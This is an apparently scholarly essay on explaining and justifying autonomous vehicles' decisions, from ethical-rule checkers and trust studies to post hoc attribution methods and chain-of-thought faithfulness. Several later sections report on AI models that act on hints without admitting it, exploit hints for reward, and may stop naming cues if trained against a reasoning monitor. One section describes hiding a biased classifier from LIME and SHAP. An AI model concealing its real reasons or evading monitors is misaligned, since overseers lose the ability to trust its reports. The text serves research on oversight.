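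With invented numbers, and a battery too low for both the job and the trip back, the calculation might look like this:

| | Answer | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from the urgent case | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | – |
| Argument from the non-urgent case | – | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Expected usefulness | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 10.5 |

The robot answers the call. Its stored arguments show that it did so because there was a 10% chance of an emergency and the principle about emergencies carries far more weight than the one about recharging. But if the chance of an emergency drops to 5% and the usefulness scores stay the same, the totals become 7 and 10.75, and the robot goes to recharge instead, possibly leaving a patient to die.

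Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a rescue attempt. They say that the robot may not be verifiably ethical, but that its behaviour is always justifiable. The second claim is generous, because the weights of 100 and 5 justify leaving the patient only to someone who already accepts them. For dangerous systems, which surely include a shuttle in traffic, they would let the principles override usefulness completely, even if the system sometimes has to stop because no option is permissible.

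### The line-crossing under three rules

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, designers give every action and every fact about the outcome a number, negative if it is bad, zero if it is neutral and positive if it is good. Software can then test a plan against several moral rules. A plan passes the *utilitarian* test, a consequentialist one, if no reachable outcome has a higher total. It passes the *duty-based* test if it contains no action that is bad in itself, and the *do-no-harm* test if it doesn't cause anything bad.

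The doctrine of *double effect*, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, allows an act with a foreseen harmful effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent doesn't intend the harm, the harm isn't the means of achieving the good result, and the good result outweighs the harm. The 2022 paper mentions double effect as a more complicated principle but doesn't encode it. The same ingredients provide much of what is needed to encode it, as long as the software can also identify which effects the plan relies on.

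Suppose the shuttle has 12 passengers and the van will stay for another five minutes. Passing at once saves 12 × 5 = 60 passenger-minutes. The designers have decided that a serious injury is as bad as a million passenger-minutes of delay. The van hides part of the opposite lane, and passing at once carries a 20-in-a-million risk of serious injury, so the expected harm is equivalent to 20 passenger-minutes. The shuttle could also spend half a minute edging out to look round the van first. This saves only 12 × 4.5 = 54 passenger-minutes but cuts the risk to two in a million.

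| Option | Minutes saved | Expected harm | Balance | Utilitarian | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pass at once | 60 | 20 | 40 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Edge out, look, then pass | 54 | 2 | 52 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The utilitarian rule does not permit passing at once, because edging out is better, although passing at once is better than waiting. If the planner had never considered edging out, the rule would have permitted passing at once. A report that the shuttle "chose the best option" therefore means little unless it lists the options the planner considered.

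The duty-based rule allows all three, because the traffic code in this example has an exception for obstructions and the designers have labelled the crossing neutral. Without the exception, they would label it bad, and the rule would allow only waiting. The risk to the cyclist doesn't affect the result in either case.

Under the doctrine of double effect, the crossing is neutral in itself and the shuttle does not aim to hurt anyone. To check whether the harm is a means, the software can delete it from its model of the plan and see whether the plan still works. It does, because the shuttle gets past the van whether or not anyone is hurt. The 60 minutes saved outweigh the expected harm of 20, but the doctrine sets no minimum ratio of benefit to harm. If the designers required a ratio of at least 10, the rule would permit edging out, which has a ratio of 27, but not passing at once, which has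 a ratio of 3.

The condition about means would matter more if the cyclist were in plain view and the shuttle pulled out anyway, counting on her to swerve onto the pavement. If the software removes her swerve from the plan to test it, the shuttle hits her, so forcing her off the road is the means of getting past. Double effect forbids this no matter how much time it saves. The utilitarian rule would allow it if the shuttle carried enough passengers, and the duty-based rule would allow it unless its list of bad actions included forcing people off the road.

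People supply all the values behind these verdicts. The method in the 2022 paper doesn't require those values to be consistent, so designers can label an action as neutral when all its effects are bad. The table above treats delay as a lost benefit, not as a harm. If delay counted as a harm, waiting could fail the double-effect test.

### Reporting which rule decided

After running the tests, the software can work out which facts determined the verdict. Suppose a plan crosses a solid line where no exception applies and also breaks the speed limit. Either violation alone makes the plan impermissible under the duty-based rule. If the report mentioned only the speeding, an engineer might fix that and still have an impermissible plan. The method in the 2022 paper therefore finds each sufficient reason and then the set of things a new plan would have to avoid.

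A report on the shuttle under the doctrine of double effect might read: "Passing at once was permitted. The traffic code allows it, endangering others was neither the aim nor the means, and the 60 passenger-minutes saved outweighed an expected harm of 20." The cyclist may well be appalled to learn that someone weighed her safety against five minutes for a dozen people, but the report is useful to a regulator because it shows the figures that are open to dispute.

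The software also answers contrastive questions. In the paper's example, a railway conductor could pull a lever to divert a train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The planning system, which follows the do-no-harm principle, recommends leaving the lever alone, and the conductor asks why. The software finds no permissible plan that includes pulling the lever, so it makes one without applying the principle and reports that the plan violates it because pulling the lever would cause one person's death. The conductor then asks the same question under utilitarianism, learns that pulling the lever is permissible because it would save five people although one would die, and pulls it.

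This is a reasonable way to think through an open decision. After an accident, however, an operator could use the same feature to try different principles until finding one that permitted what the shuttle did. A justification given afterwards is much more credible if the operator fixed the principle and the values before the trip and the log records which version was in force.

### Can people work out the principle?

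Understanding a robot's principle should help someone predict what the robot will do in a new situation. The 2022 paper tested this online with 300 people and analysed the results from 245, excluding those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty.

Participants first read a similar dilemma, the trolley problem, about a man at a lever and a runaway trolley. They then read a robot's verdict and its reason. The utilitarian robot said pulling the lever was permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. The duty-based robot also said it was permissible, but because pulling a lever is not inherently bad. The do-no-harm robot said it was impermissible because it would cause one person's death. Each explanation had a plain version and a contrastive version, which added a verdict on doing nothing.

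Participants then considered a different dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. They rated how likely the robot was to judge pushing ethical, refraining ethical, both ethical, or neither ethical. They were told to set aside their own moral views.

People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other two reasons. The comparison between the utilitarian and duty-based groups is the most informative. Both had read that pulling the lever was permissible, so their different predictions must have come from the reason rather than the verdict. The contrastive versions tended to have stronger effects than the plain versions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

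This is good evidence that people can learn a simple principle from one sentence and apply it elsewhere. However, the study used only two closely related dilemmas and described its robot only in text. It could not test whether people would notice that a robot had stated one principle and acted on another.

### What justifications do to people's judgements

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* compares justifications with explanations in three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, about robots that have to break one norm to uphold another. An explanation covers only why the robot acted, whereas a justification also names the norm or value it upheld. Justifications did more than explanations to soften moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice.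 The paper concludes that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still respect its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

A robot's breach of a norm can be justified only by a more important norm. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people about three robots that deceived someone. Participants generally approved of a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would soon be home. They approved least of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a holiday home. Sparing the woman fresh grief is a plausible reason to lie to her, but it is hard to think of a reason that would justify the secret filming.

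Other experiments suggest limits:

- In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner, either human or robotic, led participants into a hazard. If the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, this repaired every aspect of its trustworthiness. If it explained that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk, this repaired only its perceived ability, not its perceived benevolence or integrity.
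- *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared robots that described their behaviour as good, logical or normal, or as serving themselves or others. These descriptions made little difference to moral judgements or trust.
- Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, criticise earlier studies in which a robot explained a generous offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. A reason has to be believable for a robot if it is to allay suspicion.

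The result about errors and choices suggests that the shuttle's operator has an incentive to describe a choice as an error. "The planner accepted a small risk to save time" resembles the explanation that failed to repair trust in the partner's benevolence and integrity, and the public would probably respond better to "The cameras missed her." An investigator should check any claim of error against the list of objects that the shuttle detected.

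Results are more encouraging for robots that refuse an instruction. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied commands that broke a norm and also exceeded the robot's abilities. Their results suggest that the robot should consistently mention the norm when it refuses. If a passenger tells the shuttle to drive down a pedestrian street that is also too narrow for it, its answer should include "I'm not allowed to drive there", whether or not it mentions the width.

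All these studies measure people's reactions, and a false justification could do just as well as a true one.

### Rules written in advance

An operator can make its justifications easier to check by publishing the rules before the system acts. One approach is to write SLEEC requirements, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers start from broad values such as privacy and autonomy and derive rules for a particular machine. Each rule has a trigger, a response and often a list of exceptions, called *defeaters*, which begin with "unless". In a common example, a care robot opens the curtains when a resident asks, unless she is undressed, in which case it tells her why it is leaving them closed. Another exception can cover a resident who would find the refusal very distressing.

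A rule for the shuttle could read:

- When a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, the shuttle waits behind it,
- unless the vehicle has not moved for 30 seconds and the shuttle can see the next 60 metres of the opposite lane, in which case it may pass,
- unless someone is in those 60 metres, in which case it waits and tells its passengers why.

The operator can then justify a crossing by citing the clause that applied. If the shuttle pulled out when it could see only 20 metres, no clause covers the manoeuvre, and the cyclist can point this out. Software can also check the rules for conflicts before the service opens. For example, a rule that the shuttle must make way for an ambulance within five seconds could conflict with the rule above.

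Written rules cover only what their writers thought of. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh waiting at a crossing for the lights to change. It blocked the dropped kerb, so a student in a wheelchair could not get off the road. The robot was doing what its designers intended, but it had no concept of being in someone's way.

#### Ranking the rules

Rules also need an order of importance. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a robot is sent to a shop that sells a watch and a pair of glasses, with enough money for only one. Its rules are to leave the shop with as many items as possible and never to leave with an item it hasn't paid for. The designers write these rules in a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually", and give each a priority and a weight. The robot can use the weights to trade off violations of rules with the same priority, but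 it never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy a lower one, however many violations of the lower rule this would prevent. Since the ban on shoplifting has the higher priority, the robot buys one item and leaves the other.

A robot asked why it didn't take everything can compare what it did with the alternative and report that taking everything would have meant stealing. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) tested answers of this kind against two variants, with about 90 participants. People found them significantly easier to understand than either variant. The type of answer also affected how far people trusted the robot to obey norms in a principled way, but the advantage of these answers over one of the variants fell just short of significance.

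Strict priorities work well for shoplifting, which the robot can avoid entirely, but less well for risk. If any risk of injury outranked any amount of delay, the shuttle could never pass the van, and arguably could never leave the depot. The designers would have to set a level below which a risk doesn't count, and this would be one of the most important ethical decisions in the system.

#### Germany's rule for unavoidable harm

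German law ranks the interests a driverless vehicle must protect. Section 1e(2), number 2, of the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to be able to follow traffic rules on its own and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance, giving the protection of human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system must not weight the people involved by personal characteristics.

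If the shuttle had to choose between hitting the cyclist and scraping the van, the law would require it to scrape the van. If it had to endanger either a young cyclist or an elderly pedestrian, it could not consider their ages. But the number of people in danger isn't a personal characteristic, so the law's wording doesn't settle whether the system may endanger one person to save five. The utilitarian and do-no-harm rules conflict on this question.

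The ranking applies only when harm is unavoidable. The shuttle could have waited on the day of the fall, so the ranking would not help to justify the crossing. The next items in the list are more relevant because they cover a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law. It must enter a minimal-risk state, such as a safe stop, and suggest manoeuvres to its remote supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. Unless traffic law makes an exception for obstructions, a shuttle in Germany would therefore have to stop behind the van and let a person decide, and that person could later be asked for reasons. When the vehicle decides alone, section 1g doesn't require the keeper to store the rule it applied.

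### When the controller learned its behaviour

All these methods assume that the system has principles to consult. An end-to-end network trained on driving examples contains no entry for "life before property". If it cites this principle, the explanation may be only a rationalisation. Langley rejects such accounts even when they are plausible, and rules out opaque policies learned from large datasets as a basis for explainable agency. Baum and colleagues think an outsider could perhaps reconstruct a learned system's arguments, but concede that these might not reflect its true reasons. Polished moral reasoning is not evidence that the system applied a principle, because language models can produce it convincingly. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026) could tell the models' justifications from human ones less than 75% of the time.

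The best place to look for the ethical basis is in the decisions people made when they built the system, provided they wrote them down. The shuttle's makers chose the training examples and decided how heavily to penalise collisions, delays and jerky driving. The operator chose the streets and accepted a level of risk. These are value judgements, and the cyclist can challenge them without understanding the network. People seem ready to consider who else is responsible besides the machine. In Rosero and colleagues' study, participants who read about the secret filming often held someone else responsible as well as the robot.

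Babic and colleagues imagine a patient, Tom, whom an opaque algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They argue that a surrogate model fitted to his case would give him neither the algorithm's real reason nor a good moral reason for his ranking. They think he would be better served by open debate about whether the queue reflects medical need and the chances of success, and whether it ignores race. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

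This works better for a kidney queue than for the shuttle. The queue contains many patients, so an auditor can check whether the overall pattern is fair. The cyclist is asking about one crossing, and documents can only establish how the shuttle was supposed to behave. If the makers required a clear view of 60 metres and the shuttle had one, the documents support the claim that the crossing was permissible, although the network may have sent it across for some other reason. If the shuttle had a view of only 20 metres, the documents are evidence against the company.

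The documents also need dates, to show whether a rule was adopted before or after the action it is used to justify. Babic and colleagues object to a hospital that switches from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest because its results look unfair, unless it is open about the change and can justify it. A shuttle company that adopts double effect the week after an accident deserves suspicion for the same reason.

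Engineers can do better by placing a rule checker between the network and the vehicle's controls. The network proposes several paths, the checker removes any that break a written rule, and the log stores the rule along with the data the checker used. This resembles Baum and colleagues' filter, with a learned system choosing among the remaining options. "The crossing was permitted because the opposite lane was visible for 60 metres" would then be a faithful report, because the checker would otherwise have blocked the path. The report would still not explain why the network preferred passing to waiting. And if the checker approved the crossing because it treated the area hidden by the van as clear, the company could faithfully report a justification that was wrong.

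## Whether the explanation states the real cause

Suppose the operating company tells the injured cyclist that the shuttle braked because it had detected her. She understands and probably believes this explanation, but it could still be false. The network might have reacted to a patch of glare on the road before it detected her, and a company that had only watched the video would not know.

The company's sentence would then be unfaithful, because something else caused the braking, but it would still be plausible. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation convinces its audience, whether or not it is faithful. Accident investigators need faithful explanations that they can defend in public, so Omeiza and colleagues hope that better data recording in driverless vehicles will support explanations that are "plausible and faithful".

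### Convincing but false, true but unconvincing

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies her as a static sign, and the car's written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will investigate why the cameras missed her, when the actual error was in how the system classified her.

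A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. Suppose engineers establish, by editing the shuttle's recorded images, that it braked because the shadow of a lamp post fell across its lane. The cyclist may well take this explanation for an excuse.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its reasoning is also sound. It is more useful to judge soundness separately, because a shuttle that crossed the line for a bad reason can still report that reason accurately, and an investigator would want it to. Barez and colleagues also require that the stated reasons affected the outcome and that no important cause is missing. To check whether a stated reason affected the outcome, engineers can erase the cyclist from the recorded images. To check for a missing cause, they can remove the glare, which should make no difference if the explanation doesn't mention it.

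The first experiment can mislead when there is a backup cause. If a car was following close behind the cyclist, the shuttle might brake just as hard without her, even though it originally braked because of her.

### How post hoc methods work

The methods that engineers most often apply to a trained network from outside produce a picture or a set of numbers.

For the simplest kind of *heat map*, software calculates how much the network's braking score *s* would change if a pixel *x* became slightly brighter, and colours each pixel by the size of this gradient, |∂*s*/∂*x*|. The map often looks like scattered dots. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses one of the network's later layers, in which each cell summarises a patch of the picture, and produces a smooth blob. A red blob over the cyclist shows that this part of the picture affected the braking score, but not whether the network identified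 her as a cyclist or a road sign.

*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a small surrogate for one decision. The software makes many variants of the input, for example by greying out patches of the image, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum, to the network *f*:

choose *g* to minimise Σ<sub>z</sub> π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

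Here *z* is a variant, π(*z*) gives more weight to variants closer to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

*Shapley values* come from a 1953 paper by the economist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The inputs are the partners, and the output is what they divide. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present, input *i* out of *n* receives

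φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. In words, the software adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that *i* makes when its turn comes.

Suppose a simple controller looks at whether there is an oncoming cyclist, whether the road is wet and whether the shuttle is going fast. It orders this much braking, as a percentage of the maximum:

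| | No cyclist | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, low speed | 0 | 40 |
| Wet road, low speed | 0 | 60 |
| Dry road, high speed | 10 | 70 |
| Wet road, high speed | 20 | 100 |

On the day of the fall, all three inputs (the cyclist, the wet road and the speed) were present, and the controller braked at 100%. Three inputs can be added in six orders. The cyclist adds 40 percentage points of braking in the two orders where she comes first, 60 in the two where she comes second, whether after the wet road or after the speed, and 80 in the two where she comes last. Her Shapley value is the average, (40 + 40 + 60 + 60 + 80 + 80) ÷ 6 = 60. The same calculation gives 15 for the wet road and 25 for the speed, and the three values add up to 100.

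LIME's results depend on how quickly the weights π(*z*) fall with distance. If only variants that differ from the original in one input count, it gives 80 for the cyclist, 30 for the wet road and 40 for the speed. If all variants count equally, it gives 60, 15 and 25, which here happen to match the Shapley values.

These numbers are all calculated correctly. The last row of the table shows how much less the shuttle would have braked without the cyclist. It would have braked at 20%, a difference of 80 percentage points. The Shapley value is 60, but it also averages in cases with dry roads and low speeds, which were not the conditions that day.

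### How the methods held up

Anyone can check the explanation against the controller when there are only three inputs. Because nobody knows the right explanation for a real network, researchers have looked for cases in which an explanation must be wrong.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that explains the network should change completely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation maps still showed crisp outlines of the object, because the method responds strongly to edges in the picture regardless of what the network does with them. Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021 that some of these results might come from the image tasks rather than the methods. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a map is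 right, because it shows only that the map depends on the network.

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated a network's explanations by altering the pictures it was given. The alterations were too small for people to see and barely changed the network's output, but they made the heat map explaining that output take whatever shape the researchers chose.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, is more worrying for regulators because the model's owner does the cheating. The researchers built a classifier that judged defendants by race alone. LIME and SHAP test a model with artificial variants of a case, many of which look unlike any real one. So the researchers added a component that detected such variants and passed them to a second, harmless classifier. Real defendants still got the racist decision, while the explanations mostly pointed to irrelevant features.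 A shuttle company could hide a planner's disregard for cyclists in the same way, much as some diesel cars were programmed to detect emissions tests. Later versions of the methods use more realistic variants, which makes the trick harder but doesn't rule it out.

Honest users have a different problem because explanation methods disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had encountered such disagreements in their work. Many had no principled way to decide which explanation to trust. In a dispute over an accident, each side could pick the method that favored its case.

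*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that part of the problem is mathematical. Its main result covers methods, such as SHAP, that are complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, meaning that when two models are added together, their values add too. If the model can be sufficiently complicated, as neural networks can, such a method may do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether the shuttle would brake harder if the cyclist were slightly closer. The values summarise the model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs, and a flexible model can behave in almost any way near any one input without changing them.

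Despite the theorem, attributions may still be useful for some real networks, but someone who relies on them needs further evidence that the particular network is well behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. For the shuttle, this means moving the cyclist in the image and running the network again.

### A surrogate that is right 99% of the time

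Engineers often defend a surrogate model by reporting how often it agrees with the original. For a shuttle, the agreement rate can be badly misleading because emergencies are rare.

Suppose the engineers compare a surrogate with the real controller at 100,000 recorded moments. The controller brakes hard in an emergency at 500 of them (0.5%). The surrogate gives the same output as the controller at 99,000 moments, so the company reports 99% agreement.

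| | Moments | Surrogate agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99,500 | 98,900 | 99.4% |
| Emergencies | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Total | 100,000 | 99,000 | 99% |

The surrogate is wrong in four emergencies out of five. A surrogate with the single rule "never brake hard" would be wrong in all 500 emergencies, but it could still score higher overall, reaching 99.5% if it were right in every ordinary moment.

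Checking more randomly chosen moments won't help much, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about five emergencies. The engineers should simulate enough emergencies to measure agreement in them, and report that result separately. If the cyclist's lawyer receives only the overall figure, she should ask for the figure for emergencies.

Ordinary data can hide such failures in driving models. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 on recordings of real traffic with a stationary object ahead, mostly a car parked at the kerb. Only 2.5% of the model's planned paths ran into the object, compared with 58.1% in simulated scenes with an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane. Recorded traffic contains few such scenes because human drivers usually avoid getting into them.

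### Models that leave out what moved them

Systems that write out their reasons seem to avoid these difficulties. A language model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes before its answer, reads like a record of the decision. Barez and colleagues estimate that 17 of 27 recent papers using chain of thought in autonomous systems treated it as a way to interpret the model.

Researchers can't look up a model's real reason for an answer, so they add a cue to the question that suggests a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the cue evidently mattered, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

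Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the next question. When B was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the reasoning stays roughly the same across similar cases while the answer changes, something outside the written reasoning must be affecting the answer.

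By 2025, some models were trained specifically to reason at length. Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic also trained models in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a hint instead of doing the task. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

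Young then ran the six hints on 12 models with publicly available weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family and training predicted the rate better than model size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the acknowledgement rate was only 53.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. So if the shuttle used such a model, an investigator should ask for the reasoning text as well as the message passengers saw.

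Differences of a few points between models mean little in these studies, because the rates also depend on the classification method. Young found that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

#### When the cue comes through a tool

Software agents get much of their information from emails, files and databases rather than from the person instructing them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects what a model records in its reasoning. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can find out the user's political leaning. This information comes either in the user's message or from a tool, and it is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which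 the model has to infer the leaning.

The researchers checked whether the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the cue. For all 15 models, the reasoning contained this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the cue. The models were also more likely to follow a cue without recording the decision when the cue came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points depending on the model.

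Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In some models, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about cues in the user's message. Someone who asks an agent why it cancelled an order may therefore get a worse explanation if the reason was in an old email than if it was in the instructions.

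#### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Most of these clues are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the research group METR made the clues harder, for instance by hiding the answer in a puzzle within an email exchange, so that the models had to work them out in writing. METR examined 21,272 of these runs and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. An automatic detector that read the reasoning caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, whether easy or hard, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

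*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extended this to eleven models and more kinds of clue. The models rarely followed a clue without mentioning it, even when they could have worked the clue out silently. The paper warns that models could stop mentioning the clues they follow if developers train them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

This is reassuring for anyone monitoring an agent that plans something complicated, such as a sequence of fraudulent payments. It is less reassuring about the shuttle, because a network can brake for a cyclist without writing any text. The text it does write is therefore more like the reasoning in the experiments with easy clues.

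Training or adjusting a model simply to mention cues more often would also be a mistake. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) changed models' internal signals to get the models to acknowledge cues more often, and points out that this need not make them more faithful. A model may start to say it used cues that it didn't, or the adjustment may draw its attention to a cue and make it rely on that cue more.

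### Saying left and steering right

Driving models make one part of faithfulness easier to test, because anyone can compare the manoeuvre in the text with the path.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected a thousand rare scenarios, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. They had ten models reason about scenes from it and plan a path. Software then compared the steering and acceleration described in each model's reasoning with those in its path. At least one stated action disagreed with the path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten, but its stated actions all matched its path in only 14% of scenarios.

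NVIDIA reports a very different consistency score for Alpamayo-R1, up to 0.85, but it used another version of the model and a more lenient measure, and Wagner and colleagues deliberately chose unusual scenes. On average, about 60% of Alpamayo 1.5's individual actions matched. A regulator who wants to use a consistency figure has to specify both the measure and the scenes.

Wagner and colleagues extracted the actions from each model's text and had a simple model of vehicle motion carry them out. For eight of the ten models, the resulting paths were usually better than the originals. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose original paths were better than those derived from their text. An investigator who finds a mismatch can therefore tell that the text is a poor account of the manoeuvre, but not whether the manoeuvre was a mistake.

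*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* applied an even simpler check. In scenes where the text described a move to the left or right, it tested whether the vehicle ended up on that side. A model called AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, and Alpamayo-1.5 in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The kind of manoeuvre may explain part of the gap. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests turns at junctions, whereas Alpamayo's text often describes a small nudge round an obstacle. If the road bends right, a vehicle that nudges left can still end up further right. That would explain some of Alpamayo's mismatches, but its text still poorly predicts where the vehicle will go.

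#### Does the text change the path?

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the text affected the path, since the network could choose the path first and generate the text afterwards. To find out, researchers have to change the text and see whether the path changes.

In 2025, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models trained without it still planned well, so the researchers suggested that the reasoning was a by-product rather than a step in planning the path. But the study compared differently trained models, so it doesn't show whether a particular model uses the reasoning it writes to plan.

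*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* tested this by editing the text of trained models while keeping the camera images the same. One edit changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". As a control, the researchers also reworded the text without changing its meaning. They measured how far each edit moved the path, subtracted the effect of the rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

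For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and another model, ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with dots had an average effect of about 16%, compared with 3% for edits that changed the decision. These two models seem to need some text in that position, but its content hardly matters. Similarly, when Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models' reasoning so random that it became nonsense, the models still planned mostly sensible paths.

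The reasons do at least depend on the scene. When the researchers erased an object that a model had cited, the model's new text no longer mentioned it. However, the planned path didn't always match the manoeuvre in the new text. Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car eight metres ahead from lengthwise to sideways across the lane. The share of Alpamayo-1.5's texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99%, but the average distance it planned to travel changed by only 41 centimetres.

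A model can also understand a scene without driving accordingly. *CausalDriveBench* asked 13 models what was causing a vehicle's behaviour and what would happen if, for example, a green light turned red. Their accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of their paths (*r* = −0.1). An operator therefore can't use good answers in such a test as evidence that the vehicle acts on the causes it names.

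#### Making the words count

Developers are trying to link a system's explanations more closely to its actions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews several approaches, including rewards for agreement between text and path, models that revise a decision before acting on it, and monitors that reject paths that contradict the text. According to the paper, guarantees still come mainly from rule-based software outside the network.

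Wagner and colleagues' experiment is a simple example of such an arrangement. If separate software drives only according to the text, then "nudge left" causes the vehicle to move left. The stated reason is harder to verify, because if the text is "nudge left because of the parked van", it remains untested whether the van led the network to write "nudge left". Training labels like those of *XCoT-VLA* may make this problem worse, because choosing the reason that best fits the scene selects a plausible reason, which may not be the real one.

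### Looking inside the network

If the text is unreliable, engineers can look at the network's internal signals. After a crash, these can reveal whether the network missed the hazard or detected it and failed to act, which recordings alone leave unclear.

Cercola and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal signals, on Alpamayo-1.5 to tell scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one. Given one scene of each kind, the probe would pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. The network therefore contained information about whether an obstacle was present, but in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, at least some of the planned paths ran into it.

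Removing the record of the vehicle's recent motion changed Alpamayo-1.5's planned speed and distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written reasoning changed them least. The model was largely keeping to the vehicle's existing speed. If the shuttle did the same, the explanation "I kept going because the lane was clear" would be false, because the lane would have had little effect on the decision.

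A probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, so the researchers also pushed the network's path generator away from the obstacle while it was producing a path, leaving the network's weights unchanged. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The generator could therefore brake, but the network's information about the obstacle had too little influence on it. In a separate set of simulated locations, using a position estimated from the network's own signals cut the share from 65% to 11.7%. All the tests took place in a simulator, and the researchers don't yet know how well the estimates would work in different surroundings.

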